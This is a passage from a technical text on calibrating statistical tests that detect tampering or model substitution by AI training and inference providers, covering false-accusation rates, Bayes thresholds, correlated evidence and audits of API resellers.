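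A large dataset can contain too few runs to measure a low false-accusation rate. Karvonen and colleagues report how well DiFR detects tampering at a false-accusation rate of 1%, using batches of up to 10,000 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, they kept half of their pooled honest data for testing. That half contains about 800,000 tokens, enough for only 80 non-overlapping batches of 10,000. Even if none of those batches produced a false accusation, that would rule out only rates above 3.7%. Their results are good evidence that the scores separate honest runs from altered ones, but they can't confirm a false-accusation rate of 1% at this batch size.

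### Why a fitted bell curve misjudges rare scores

A verifier with a few hundred honest runs could fit a bell curve to the scores and use it to set a threshold for a 0.1% false-accusation rate. Karvonen and colleagues mention that practitioners may prefer parametric models, which assume a shape for the distribution, when they study low false-accusation rates. Choosing the wrong shape is dangerous, as their own data from honest runs show. The table compares the scores of single tokens with a bell curve that has the same mean and standard deviation.

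| Honest runs | Standard deviation | Score that 1% should exceed, by the bell curve | Score that 1% did exceed | Score that 0.01% should exceed, by the bell curve | Score that 0.01% did exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one H200 GPU | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one H200 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one A100 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 6.53 |

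On the A100, the threshold calculated from a bell curve is almost exactly right for flagging 1% of honest tokens, but far too low for flagging 0.01%. A verifier who set the threshold at 0.95 would expect to flag one honest token in 10,000 but would flag more than one in 1,000. The bell curve fits poorly because most honest tokens match the verifier's choice and score exactly 0, while a few have large gaps. Averaging many tokens brings the distribution closer to a bell curve, but slowly when a few tokens contribute most of the average.

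Training has the same problem. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on training that adds random noise to protect the people in the data. Untrusted GPUs compute the gradients, and a secure area of an ordinary processor recomputes a random tenth of the steps. Without tampering, the two results differ by a tiny amount on most steps, but on rare steps the difference is ten times larger than usual. These rare steps typically include an example whose gradient is right at the training method's size limit. A tolerance wide enough for them would let a cheater alter every step by that much, so Ge and colleagues repeat the unusual steps at higher precision before deciding, and they cap the total discrepancy across a run.

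The test in the running example would also flag more honest intervals if the scores had the same mean and standard deviation but a heavier tail. Under a rescaled Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a threshold of 3.09 would flag 0.6% of honest intervals instead of 0.1%, and a threshold of 4 would flag 0.3% instead of 0.003%. A hundred honest runs would rarely reveal the difference, because under either distribution an average of fewer than one would score above 3.09.

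### When the calibration runs differ from the party's runs

Exchangeability fails when the calibration runs differ from an honest party's runs in a way that affects the score. A verifier can check for this by computing p-values for new honest runs. If the calibration is sound, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 5% below 0.05. If they cluster near 0, the test will accuse too many honest parties.

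A common mistake is to count tokens from the same run as independent runs. Karvonen and colleagues collected more than 600,000 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B on each honest set-up. If the tokens on one A100 were independent evidence about honest providers, their average score of 0.02 would have a standard error of about 0.0003. But splitting the same model across four A100s gives an average that rounds to 0.00, more than 30 standard errors away. Tokens from one run share the same hardware and software, so even a huge number of them gives little information about the next set-up. Comparing the averages of whole runs reveals the mistake, because they differ by much more than this standard error can explain.

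Karvonen and colleagues split their data into training and test halves token by token, so both halves can contain parts of the same answer. A verifier who wants to know how the test will perform on a new run has to hold out whole runs from training.

Whole runs can also be too similar to show how much honest runs vary. Ge and colleagues made 32 calibration runs in their first stage, four for each configuration. The four runs used the training data in the same order and differed only in the added noise, so, as the paper acknowledges, they understate how much independent runs vary. Ge and colleagues chose thresholds meant to keep the probability of stopping an honest run below 0.1%, but most checks of this used the calibration runs themselves. For one model, they fixed the thresholds, announced a new run in advance, and calculated that the probability of stopping it was at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰.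 That probability covers only the verifier's random choice of steps to check in that run, so it doesn't predict how often other honest runs would be stopped. A single run without a false accusation rules out only false-accusation rates above 95%.

New hardware or software can also make an old calibration wrong. Ge and colleagues recalibrate whenever the type of GPU or the verifier's own software changes. When the trainer's software changes, they compare new honest scores with the calibrated range and recalibrate if the scores fall outside it. In one such comparison, covering 3,770 checks, the average discrepancy was between 0.81 and 1.23 times its calibrated value for six tasks and lower for the other two. They kept their thresholds, partly because they had calculated that a 20% rise would leave every model family at or near its target. The largest rise was slightly more than that, at 23%.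 Longer runs also need new limits, since the total discrepancy in an honest run grows with the number of steps.

A verifier who calibrates only on their own machines may set the threshold too low for honest providers who use different hardware. Karvonen and colleagues used an H200 GPU as the reference. When an H200 also generated the text, one honest Qwen3-30B-A3B token in 1,000 scored above 0.01. When a single A100 generated it, at least one in 100 did, so a threshold of 0.01 would flag honest tokens at least ten times as often as the verifier intended.

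Karvonen and colleagues found a warning sign of this bias. One of their measures, the average improbability of the chosen tokens, shouldn't depend on the random seed, but their classifier did slightly better than chance at using it to detect a changed seed. The classifier was detecting differences in hardware, because the honest pool combined several hardware set-ups while each suspect provider had only one. A verifier can run this kind of check deliberately by testing for a change that doesn't affect the score. Any success above chance indicates a fault in the calibration.

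Tampered runs in the calibration set cause the opposite error. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why outliers in the reference data usually make conformal p-values too high, which makes accusations too rare. If 5% of the supposedly honest scores in the running example come from tampered intervals, the threshold for an α of 1% rises from 2.33 to about 2.95. The test then flags only 0.16% of honest intervals, but its power falls from 37% to 17%. This gives a dishonest trainer a reason to offer its own runs for calibration.

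### When the verifier tunes the test on the data that evaluate it

A clean record supports the 3/*n* rule only if the verifier chose the score and threshold without looking at that record. Suppose a verifier tries 20 unrelated scores on the same 100 honest runs, and the true rate of false accusations is 3% for each score. Each score has a 5% chance of a clean record, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 20 has one. A verifier who reports only that score will wrongly claim a rate below 3%. The error becomes apparent when the test flags more honest runs in a new collection than in the old one.

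Dataset inference, an early method from 2021 for accusing people of copying models, had a related flaw. It measures how far a suspect model's decision boundaries lie from the owner's private training examples and from public examples. If the distances differ enough, the owner concludes that the suspect model was derived from the private data. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, noticed that the independent model in the original evaluation had learned from the same public examples that trained the detector. The evaluation therefore didn't test the most important case, an innocent developer with different data of the same kind.

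Szyller and colleagues then proved that the method can accuse such a developer. In a simplified linear setting, the probability of a false accusation depends on how many private examples the owner reveals, and was still 31% with 10,000, although the method's creators had presented ten as enough. For neural networks, they proved that two models with the same structure, trained on separate data from the same distribution, are likely to have similar average distances to their decision boundaries. They concluded that revealing more examples wouldn't prevent false accusations. The theorem doesn't give the false accusation rate for any real dataset, but their experiments also produced confident false accusations when the owner could only query the suspect model.

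### A test that flagged 15.8% instead of 5%

STAMP tests whether a trainer used a dataset without permission. The data owner rewrites the dataset several times, using a different secret key each time to leave a faint statistical pattern in the wording. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. If a model predicts the published version better than the private ones, the owner concludes that the model trained on it. STAMP decides this with a paired *t*-test, which assumes that a model that never saw the data would, on average, predict the published and private versions equally well.

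*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) tested that assumption on models that had not trained on the data, using 1,000 random sets of keys for each model. At a stated false-positive rate of 5%, STAMP flagged up to 15.8% of the draws for MMLU, a collection of exam questions. If the draws are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 18%, so chance can't explain the excess.

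The average difference is close to zero across all the sets of keys, but an owner publishes with only one set. For LLaMA-3-8B on MMLU, the average difference varied across sets with a standard deviation of about 2.7. Some versions are easier to predict than others, and a *t*-test over 1,000 questions detects this and counts it as evidence of training. Like tokens from one run, the questions aren't independent evidence, because they all share one set of keys. STAMP also recommends clipping the most extreme 5% of differences. Huang and colleagues found that clipping pushed the average toward an accusation, and the false-accusation rate was above the stated rate for every model and dataset they tried.

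Their own method gets its null distribution from the random choice of key. The owner picks 250 word pairs at random from a large list as the key and edits the dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. The owner then measures whether the model's output favours these pairs over the rest of the list. The p-value is the probability that another random choice of pairs would score at least as high. If the model never saw the dataset, the owner's choice is just one random draw among many, so the ranking argument for conformal p-values applies to any model. In tests with 1,000 random keys on each of two models, the measured rate of false accusations was close to the stated rate and generally below it.

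### A rule that accepts only p-values above 0.95

Inference.net pays GPU owners in its network to answer requests, and *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes how it checks the owners. For each token, the GPU owner returns the log-probabilities (logarithms of the model's probabilities) of the most likely candidates. The verifier recomputes the log-probabilities at randomly chosen positions and keeps the candidates that appear in both lists. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two sets of log-probabilities using *D*, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The verifier accepts the owner as honest if the p-value is at least 0.95.

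Valid p-values are uniform for honest parties, so this rule would fail the 95% of honest owners whose p-values fell below 0.95. In Singh's experiments, however, honest owners with two types of GPU got p-values above 0.999. Owners who served a copy with 8-bit weights got about 0.150, and owners who substituted a model a third of the size got about 0.006.

The p-values for honest parties are so high because the two collections are nearly identical. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes two independent samples, which would differ by chance even if they came from the same model. Here both sides compute the same quantities for the same text, so only small numerical differences remain. The result is therefore not a true p-value, and neither 0.95 nor 5% is the rule's false-accusation rate. An ordinary test at 5% would also have accepted the 8-bit copy.

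For a fixed sample size, the reported number falls as *D* rises, so the rule amounts to a limit on *D*. With 40 positions and ten candidates at each, each collection contains up to 400 numbers, and the standard formula converts the 0.95 threshold into a limit on *D* of about 0.037. The 8-bit copy's result corresponds to a *D* of about 0.08. The limit worked in these experiments, but measuring how often it would accuse an honest owner requires counting how many independent honest owners it flags.

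The limit also changes with the amount of data. Suppose an honest owner's hardware produces a constant *D* of 0.02. With 400 numbers in each collection, the reported p-value is nearly 1 and the owner passes. With 4,000, the p-value falls to 0.40 and the same owner fails. A verifier can avoid this by using *D* itself as the discrepancy score, fixing the number of positions, and ranking each owner's *D* among those of honest owners with comparable hardware. The resulting conformal p-value is valid even though the two collections are near-copies, because the honest owners' collections are near-copies too.

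## Setting the threshold: costs, prior probability and the ROC curve

A verifier can use a good calibration set to find how often each threshold would flag an honest party, but choosing the best threshold also requires knowing how much harm each kind of error does and how common tampering is. Many verifiers instead set α at 5% or 1% out of habit.

### The Bayes rule for accusing

If a false accusation would cost an honest trainer $2 million in lost contracts and missed tampering would cost the customer $100,000, the cost ratio is 20. We also assume that correct decisions cost nothing, and let π be the prior, the probability the verifier assigns to tampering before seeing the score.

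The score changes this probability to a new value, *p*. If the verifier flags the party, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false accusation, because 1 − *p* is the probability that the party is honest. If the verifier lets the party pass, the expected cost is *p* × the cost of missed tampering. Flagging is cheaper when:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of false accusation / cost of missed tampering

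The left-hand side is the odds of tampering given the score. By Bayes' theorem, these odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds, π / (1 − π). Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the rule:

**flag when likelihood ratio > (cost of false accusation / cost of missed tampering) × (1 − π) / π**

This is the likelihood-ratio test from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, except that the costs and the prior, rather than α, determine the cut-off.

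In the running example, suppose the prior for one interval is 10%. The likelihood ratio must then exceed 20 × 9 = 180. Since the likelihood ratio of a score *s* is exp(2*s* − 2), the threshold is 1 + ln(180)/2, or about 3.6. The table shows how the threshold changes with the prior when the cost ratio stays at 20.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio must exceed | Threshold | Honest intervals flagged (α) | Tampered intervals flagged (power) |
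|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2.50 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 10% | 180 | 3.60 | 0.016% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 1,980 | 4.80 | 0.00008% | 0.3% |

The power is low because a single interval rarely provides enough evidence to justify the risk of a false accusation. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 intervals were tampered with, and that each missed tampering costs 1 and each false accusation costs 20. Never flagging anything costs 100, and the Bayes threshold of 3.6 costs only slightly less, at 97. The conventional 1% threshold of 2.33 costs 241, which is worse than not testing at all, because it misses 63 tampered intervals and flags about nine honest ones.

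The Bayes threshold is also hard to calibrate. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming a false-accusation rate of 0.016% takes nearly 19,000 honest re-runs with none flagged, which use as much computing as training the model 19 times.

Correct decisions can have costs too. The general formula in *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game* (Sarıtas, Gezici and Yüksel, 2019) replaces each cost with the cost of deciding wrongly minus the cost of deciding correctly. If arbitration costs the customer $50,000 even when the accusation is right, catching a tamperer saves only $50,000. The cost ratio then rises to 40 and the threshold to 3.94, and power falls to 2.6%.

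Missed tampering and false accusations usually harm different people. A customer who checks a trainer loses money when tampering goes unnoticed but may lose nothing by accusing an honest trainer, so would prefer a low threshold. Penalties for false alarms, like those in Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, give an auditor a reason to consider the trainer's losses.

### The base-rate error

Suppose one trainer in ten tampers, and each of them tampers with one interval in ten. An interval picked at random then has a prior of 1%. A verifier checks 10,000 such intervals at the 1% threshold of 2.33:

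- 100 intervals are tampered, and the test flags 37 of them.
- 9,900 are honest, and the test flags 99 of them.

Only 37 of the 136 flags are correct, so the probability of tampering given a flag is 27%. Reading a 1% false-accusation rate as a 99% probability of guilt is the base-rate error, because it ignores the prior probability of tampering.

Lowering the false-accusation rate makes the test's flags more reliable than raising its power does. Even if the test caught all 100 tampered intervals, about half of its flags would still be false. With the threshold raised to 3.09, it flags about 14 tampered intervals and 10 honest ones, so 58% of its flags are correct, but it catches less than half as much tampering as at the lower threshold.

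The 27% is an average over all flags. With the same prior, the probability of tampering is 13% for a score of exactly 2.33 and 80% for a score of 4. A verifier should therefore report the score or its likelihood ratio as well as the flag.

### Standards of proof as cost ratios

The Bayes rule can also be written as a threshold on *p*, the probability of tampering. For a cost ratio *R*, the verifier should flag when *p* exceeds *R* / (*R* + 1). If both errors are equally bad, the ratio is 1 and the threshold is 50%, which matches the "more likely than not" standard in civil cases. A ratio of 20 raises the threshold to about 95%, and a ratio of 99 raises it to 99%.

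Günther (2026) defends this approach for courts in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*. He argues that judges should minimise expected "justice costs", which gives them a threshold for finding someone guilty. In his account, the judge also starts from a prior probability of guilt, so the dispute over priors arises in court too.

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) shows that convicting at 91% certainty (10/11), as many people think Blackstone's ratio implies, doesn't generally produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. The ratio of errors depends partly on how well the jury can tell the guilty from the innocent.

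The running example has the same problem. With a cost ratio of 10, the Bayes rule flags an interval when the probability of tampering reaches 91%, whatever the prior. It misses about 36 tampered intervals for each honest one it flags if half of all intervals are tampered, and about 170 if a tenth are. The 91% applies only to a score exactly at the threshold, while the ratio of errors depends on all the scores.

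A contract that promised "no more than one false accusation per ten missed cases" would therefore set a different standard from one that treated a false accusation as ten times as bad as a missed case. The law article *Burden of Proof* argues against starting from a ratio of errors. It draws a comparison with medicine, where nobody would choose a treatment threshold by asking how many untreated patients are worth one unnecessary treatment. Doctors weigh the probability of disease against the benefits and side effects of treatment. A verifier who follows this advice should write down how harmful each error is and the prior probability of tampering, use them to set the threshold, and accept the error ratio that results.

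### Reading an ROC curve for an accusation

The slope of the ROC curve at any point is the likelihood ratio at the corresponding threshold, so the Bayes rule's threshold is at the point where the slope equals the cut-off. For a cut-off of 180, that point is almost in the left-hand corner, at a false-accusation rate of 0.016%.

The area under the whole curve, or AUC, can be misleading because most of it comes from thresholds that no verifier would use. Half of the horizontal axis covers false-accusation rates above 50%. For comparison with the score in the running example, an invented alternative gives 30% of tampered intervals a score that no honest interval reaches, and scores the other 70% exactly like honest ones.

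| Measure | Running example | Alternative score |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Power at 1% false accusations | 37% | 31% |
| Power at 0.1% false accusations | 14% | 30% |
| Average power between 0% and 1% false accusations | 26% | 30% |

The running example has a much higher AUC, but the alternative catches twice as much tampering when the verifier allows only one false accusation in 1,000. The last row is based on partial AUC, the area under the part of the curve with acceptable false-accusation rates. Dividing that area by the width of the range of acceptable rates gives the average power over the range. Partial AUC is useful for comparing scores before the parties have agreed on α. Once they have, power at that α is more relevant.

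Both measures depend on the left-hand end of the curve, which is the hardest part to measure. With 84 honest audits, the measured false-positive rate moves in steps of 1.2%, so the curve can't show the power at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Drawing a smooth curve through the points has the same weakness as fitting a bell curve to honest scores.

*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) compares the power of language-model service audits that have acceptable false-accusation rates. In its own method, the verifier measures how improbable each answer is under a trusted copy of the claimed model. The verifier then adjusts for a single sampling temperature, which accounts for many permitted differences in settings, and counts the answers that are still very improbable. The limit on this count must be high enough for honest providers to pass at least 95% of audits in each of 16 to 19 permitted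 configurations.

The trial covered 26 honest endpoints, each being one provider's version of one model, and none had a false-accusation rate above 6.9%. When a cheaper model wrote a tenth of 200 answers, power ranged from 33% to 100% across four set-ups. Two older tests were run in two of these set-ups, with limits based on the same permitted configurations. They almost never flagged anything, which kept false accusations rare but left both tests with zero power.

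A less powerful test can support a stronger accusation if it makes fewer false ones. For one model, Gemma, the method caught every simulated substitution, but its worst false-accusation rate was 6.9%. For another, Qwen, it caught 69%, with a worst rate of 0.2%. At those rates, if one provider in ten substitutes models, a flagged provider has a 62% probability of having done so for Gemma and 97% for Qwen. The false-accusation rates come from resampling the answers of the same few endpoints, so the rate for a new provider could be higher. Power also varied between near-identical substitutes. In the Qwen result, the substitute was an older release served by an outside company. When the same release came from its developer's own platform, power fell to zero.

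### Choosing a rule when the parties dispute the prior

The Bayes rule has the lowest expected cost if the prior is right, but a trainer and a customer will rarely agree on one. The customer may think that one interval in ten has been tampered with, while the trainer says one in a hundred. With a cost ratio of 20, their thresholds are 3.6 and 4.8. They need to settle the prior only if the score falls between these thresholds, because otherwise both give the same verdict. A verifier can report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to a judge.

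A Neyman–Pearson test avoids the need for a prior by fixing the false-alarm rate α and maximising power. Sarıtas and colleagues describe earlier work that models environmental inspections this way, with the inspector choosing a false-alarm rate and then looking for the test that misses the fewest violations. This suits an accusation because α limits each honest party's chance of being flagged, however many others cheat, and the parties can check that limit against honest runs. However, α does not account for costs or base rates, so a test can stay within the limit and still produce mostly false flags.

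The minimax rule also needs no prior, but it does need the costs. It chooses the threshold with the smallest worst-case expected cost. Dresher, Messinger and Moglewer (1980), in *A Simplified Game Theory Model for the Optimum Alarm Level*, derived it for nuclear plants, whose inventories never balance exactly because of measurement errors. A thief takes either nothing or a fixed amount of material, and the plant sounds an alarm when the shortfall exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes false alarms cheaper but missed thefts more expensive, so the worst case is least bad where the two expected costs are equal:

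cost of false alarm × α = cost of missed theft × (1 − power)

In the running example, a cost ratio of 20 gives a minimax threshold of about 1.97. The table compares the rules at this ratio. Costs are per 1,000 intervals, and one missed tampering has a cost of 1.

| Rule | Threshold | α | Power | Cost if 10% are tampered | Cost if 50% are tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes with a 10% prior | 3.60 | 0.016% | 5.5% | 97 | 474 |
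| Neyman–Pearson with α of 1% | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 241 | 414 |
| Minimax | 1.97 | 2.4% | 51% | 488 | 488 |
| Never flag | none | 0% | 0% | 100 | 500 |

Here the minimax test flags more honest intervals than either of the other tests. It is equivalent to the Bayes rule with a 74% prior probability of tampering, which few honest trainers would accept. Its advantage is that its expected cost is the same whatever the true rate of tampering. That may suit a nuclear plant, where a missed theft could be catastrophic and an alarm only starts an investigation, but it makes the test a poor basis for a public accusation.

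Dresher and colleagues also use the formula to calculate the cost ratio that a conventional threshold implies. If the thief takes four standard deviations' worth of material, an alarm set at two standard deviations implies that the two errors are equally costly. If the thief takes only two, it implies that a false alarm is 22 times as costly as a missed theft. By the same calculation, the 1% threshold in the running example implies a cost ratio of about 64.

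For accusations, fixing α in the contract is the most defensible of these choices, because it limits an honest party's risk of being falsely flagged regardless of how common anyone thinks tampering is. The parties still need a range of plausible priors to decide how small α should be. If a flag at the agreed α would probably be false at the low end of that range, they should lower α or require more evidence.

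### How common is substitution?

Several audits have tried to measure how many services differ from the models they advertise. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 endpoints at nine companies serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. It compared collections of answers, using the method that Cai and colleagues later tested. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version, with each audit at the 1% level. Eleven of the 31 failed.

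These failures show only a difference from Meta's weights, and a contract may permit some differences, such as 8-bit weights. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect answers. Together.ai, which Liang co-founded, had disclosed quantisation and passed every test. Fireworks AI had disclosed that it reused cached answers, and one of its models failed. Some differences were large. One company's Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

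*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. It identified 17 such services in the code or text of 187 research papers and tested three of them, with eight models each. The main test used LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the answers matched a model other than the advertised one.

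Some of these matches look like cost-cutting, such as an endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini that matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Others are harder to explain that way, such as a second GPT-4o-mini endpoint that matched the larger GPT-4o. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched a model with nine billion parameters but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service on a mathematics competition, so the tool may have misidentified them. It may also have missed problems, because Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services even though its accuracy on medical questions fell from 84% to about 37%.

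Neither audit gives the rate for providers at large:

- Neither sample was random. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues chose three popular services that offered all the models they wanted to test, and they decline to generalise to the other 14. Gao and colleagues looked only at companies serving Llama models.
- Endpoints at one company share software and business practices, so they aren't independent. The three shadow services failed for five, two and four of their eight models, which is closer to three observations than to 24.
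- The results are old for such a fast-changing market. Four of the 17 shadow services had closed by the time the paper was finished.

More recent audits suggest that the rate depends heavily on which model is sold and at what price. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested relays, which pass customers' requests on to another company's model, by asking obscure factual questions that the genuine model answers consistently, even if wrongly. The test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, and six of the seven were sold as Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the lower-priced version on five of them and the higher-priced version on one.

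Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, compared 20 relays with the official services for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They flagged 7 of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price, and 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The overall rate of 45% means little, because they chose to make half the sample cheaper relays. If cheaper relays made up a tenth of the market, the same results would imply an overall rate of 25%, and if they made up nine-tenths, 65%.

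Flags in these audits can also have innocent causes. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that a changed system prompt or sampling setting can trigger a flag even when the model stays the same. One relay that Wu and colleagues flagged appeared to add a coding assistant's instructions to every request, which could have lowered its accuracy without any change of model.

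A verifier can reasonably use a higher prior for a reseller offering an expensive model at a discount than for a company charging full price. The audits don't support a precise number for either, and they all concern inference, so they provide little evidence about trainers. The true rate of tampering may also fall once providers expect someone to check.

### Correcting a flag rate for the test's errors

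Even in a random sample, the share of parties that a test flags isn't the share that tampered, because the test makes both kinds of error. If π is the true share of tamperers, the expected flag rate, *f*, is:

*f* = π × power + (1 − π) × α

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (*f* − α) / (power − α)

To measure LLMmap's errors, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three honest and three with a substitute model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. Correcting the shadow services' raw flag rate of 45.8% for these errors gives an estimated substitution rate of (0.458 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03), or 47%.

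However, these error rates come from repeated tests of only three honest endpoints, so they don't show how the tool would treat honest providers with other settings. Fang and colleagues found much higher error rates for LLMmap. It wrongly flagged 5 of 16 models when comparing each with itself. With changes to the system prompt, temperature or added reference text, it wrongly flagged honest services in 19 of 30 trials and caught 46 of 60 substitutions.

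| Source of LLMmap's error rates | α | Power | Corrected share of the 24 endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, six known endpoints | 3% | 95% | 47% |
| Fang and colleagues, each model against itself | 31% | 95% (carried over from the row above) | 23% |
| Fang and colleagues, changed settings | 63% | 77% | below zero |

The result is negative because the tool flagged the shadow services less often than it flagged honest services in the last experiment. This doesn't show that the shadow services were honest, because Fang and colleagues tested different models and were promoting a rival method. But the estimate can fall from 45.83% to zero depending on which error rates the verifier accepts, so the higher figure is not a usable prior.

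Sampling error adds more uncertainty. Even if the 24 endpoints had been an independent random sample, the 95% interval for the flag rate would run from about 26% to 67%. With the most favourable error rates, the corrected share would lie between about 25% and 70%.

The correction can also raise an estimate. In simulations with an α of 5%, the test that Gao and colleagues used had a median power of 77% against quantised and watermarked models. Their audit used a stricter α of 1%. If the test had the same power there, the corrected share of endpoints that differed from Meta's weights would be 45% instead of the observed 35%.

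The correction is useless when power is close to α. Cai and colleagues found that when an 8-bit copy answered a fifth of the requests, their test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-accusation rate. Such a test would flag about 5% of providers whether all or none of them were cheating in this way.

The correction also requires a measured false-accusation rate, which Wu and colleagues don't have. When they retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, five lost their flag and two gained one. Some relays may have changed their service between tests, but three of the five lost flags were based on small differences near the threshold. Wu and colleagues did not repeatedly test the official service against itself, which would have shown how often flags change by chance.

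## Adding up weak evidence over steps, tokens and queries

One interval, token or answer rarely provides enough evidence for an accusation. In the running example, tampering adds 2 to an interval's score, yet the 1% threshold still misses 63% of tampered intervals. If the trainer spreads the tampering more thinly, so that every interval's score rises by only 0.2, the same threshold flags 1.7% of tampered intervals, compared with 1% of honest ones. The verifier can detect tampering much more reliably by combining the scores.

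### Summing log-likelihood ratios

If scores are independent, the log-likelihood ratio of a whole set is the sum of the separate log-likelihood ratios. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging runs with a high sum is the most powerful test at any given false-accusation rate.

When tampering adds *d* to an average score, the log-likelihood ratio of a score *s* is *ds* − *d*²/2. For *d* = 0.2, this is 0.2*s* − 0.02. A tampered interval contributes 0.02 on average and an honest one −0.02, so a single interval is very weak evidence. Over 1,000 intervals, the total averages +20 under tampering and −20 under honesty, with a standard deviation of 6.3. At a total of +20, the scores are about 485 million times more probable under tampering than under honesty.

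Only *s* varies in this formula, so the verifier can simply add up the scores. Dividing by √*n* keeps the standard deviation at 1:

combined score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / √*n*

An honest run has an average combined score of 0. A run with a shift of *d* in every interval has an average of *d*√*n*, or 6.3 when *d* = 0.2 and *n* = 1,000. The total shift grows as *n*, while independent noise partly cancels and grows only as √*n*. With a threshold of 3, the test flags 0.135% of honest runs and 99.95% of tampered ones.

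### What a correlation of 0.01 does

Intervals from one run, like tokens from one run, are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose that every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and of the covariances between all ordered pairs. Here there are *n* variances of 1 and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρ:

variance of the sum = *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ = *n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

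With 1,000 intervals and a ρ of 0.01, the variance is 10.99 times as large as it would be if the intervals were independent, and the standard deviation is 3.3 times as large. A tampered run's average is therefore 1.9 standard deviations above the honest average instead of 6.3.

More intervals hardly help. For large *n*, the shift is *dn* and the standard deviation is close to *n*√ρ, so the combined score approaches *d*/√ρ = 0.2/0.1 = 2 and never exceeds it. A verifier who assumes independence also makes more false accusations as the data grow:

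| Intervals | Combined score if independent | Combined score with a correlation of 0.01 | Honest runs flagged by a naive threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 1.99 | 38% |

Raising the threshold to restore the 0.135% rate cuts the power for 1,000 intervals from 99.95% to 14%.

Each score can be modeled as the sum of a private part, which differs between intervals, and a shared part, which is the same throughout the run. Averaging removes the private parts but leaves the shared one, which explains the limit. With a correlation of 0.01, the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a shift of 0.2 is only two standard deviations of the shared part, however many intervals the verifier averages. The 1,000 intervals give the same precision as 91 independent ones, and no number of intervals can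 give more precision than 100 independent ones.

A correlation that fades with the distance between intervals lowers the combined score less. If neighbouring intervals have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, the variance is about three times as large as under independence. The combined score is then 3.7 and still grows with √*n*.

A correlation of 0.01 between scores is too small to notice in a plot of one run, but comparing whole honest runs reveals it. The average of 1,000 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, and this correlation raises it to 0.10. Ten honest runs are usually enough to show a difference that large. The verifier can then set the threshold from the measured spread between runs, and gather evidence from separate runs instead of more intervals of the same run.

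### Adding up tokens with DiFR

DiFR, the inference check of Karvonen and colleagues, adds up evidence over tokens. A model gives each candidate token a number called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens. Most inference software then adds random noise to each logit, scaled by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. A provider and a verifier who start from the same random seed add identical noise, so only a difference in the logits can make them pick different tokens. The score of a token is:

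score = verifier's highest total − verifier's total for the provider's token

If the verifier and the provider pick the same token, the score is 0. If the verifier's totals are 9.1 for "cat" and 8.9 for "dog", and the provider sent "dog", the score is 0.2, which rounding could easily explain. If the verifier's sampling limits rule out the provider's token, the score is infinite, so Karvonen and colleagues cap all scores. When sampling is switched off, there is no noise to match, and they point out that a verifier can then check any provider of an open-weight model without the provider's cooperation.

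One experiment tested three models, each in nine configurations, on 2,000 prompts with answers of up to 512 tokens. It drew random batches of tokens from each configuration, averaged the scores in each batch, and measured how well the averages separated honest configurations from altered ones.

The method needs many tokens because an altered model mostly produces the same tokens as the original. An honest run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the verifier's choice for 99% of tokens, compared with 97% for a copy with an 8-bit cache and 92% for one with 4-bit weights. For the two smaller models, detecting 4-bit weights took 100 to 500 tokens, and detecting an 8-bit cache took about 1,000 to 5,000.

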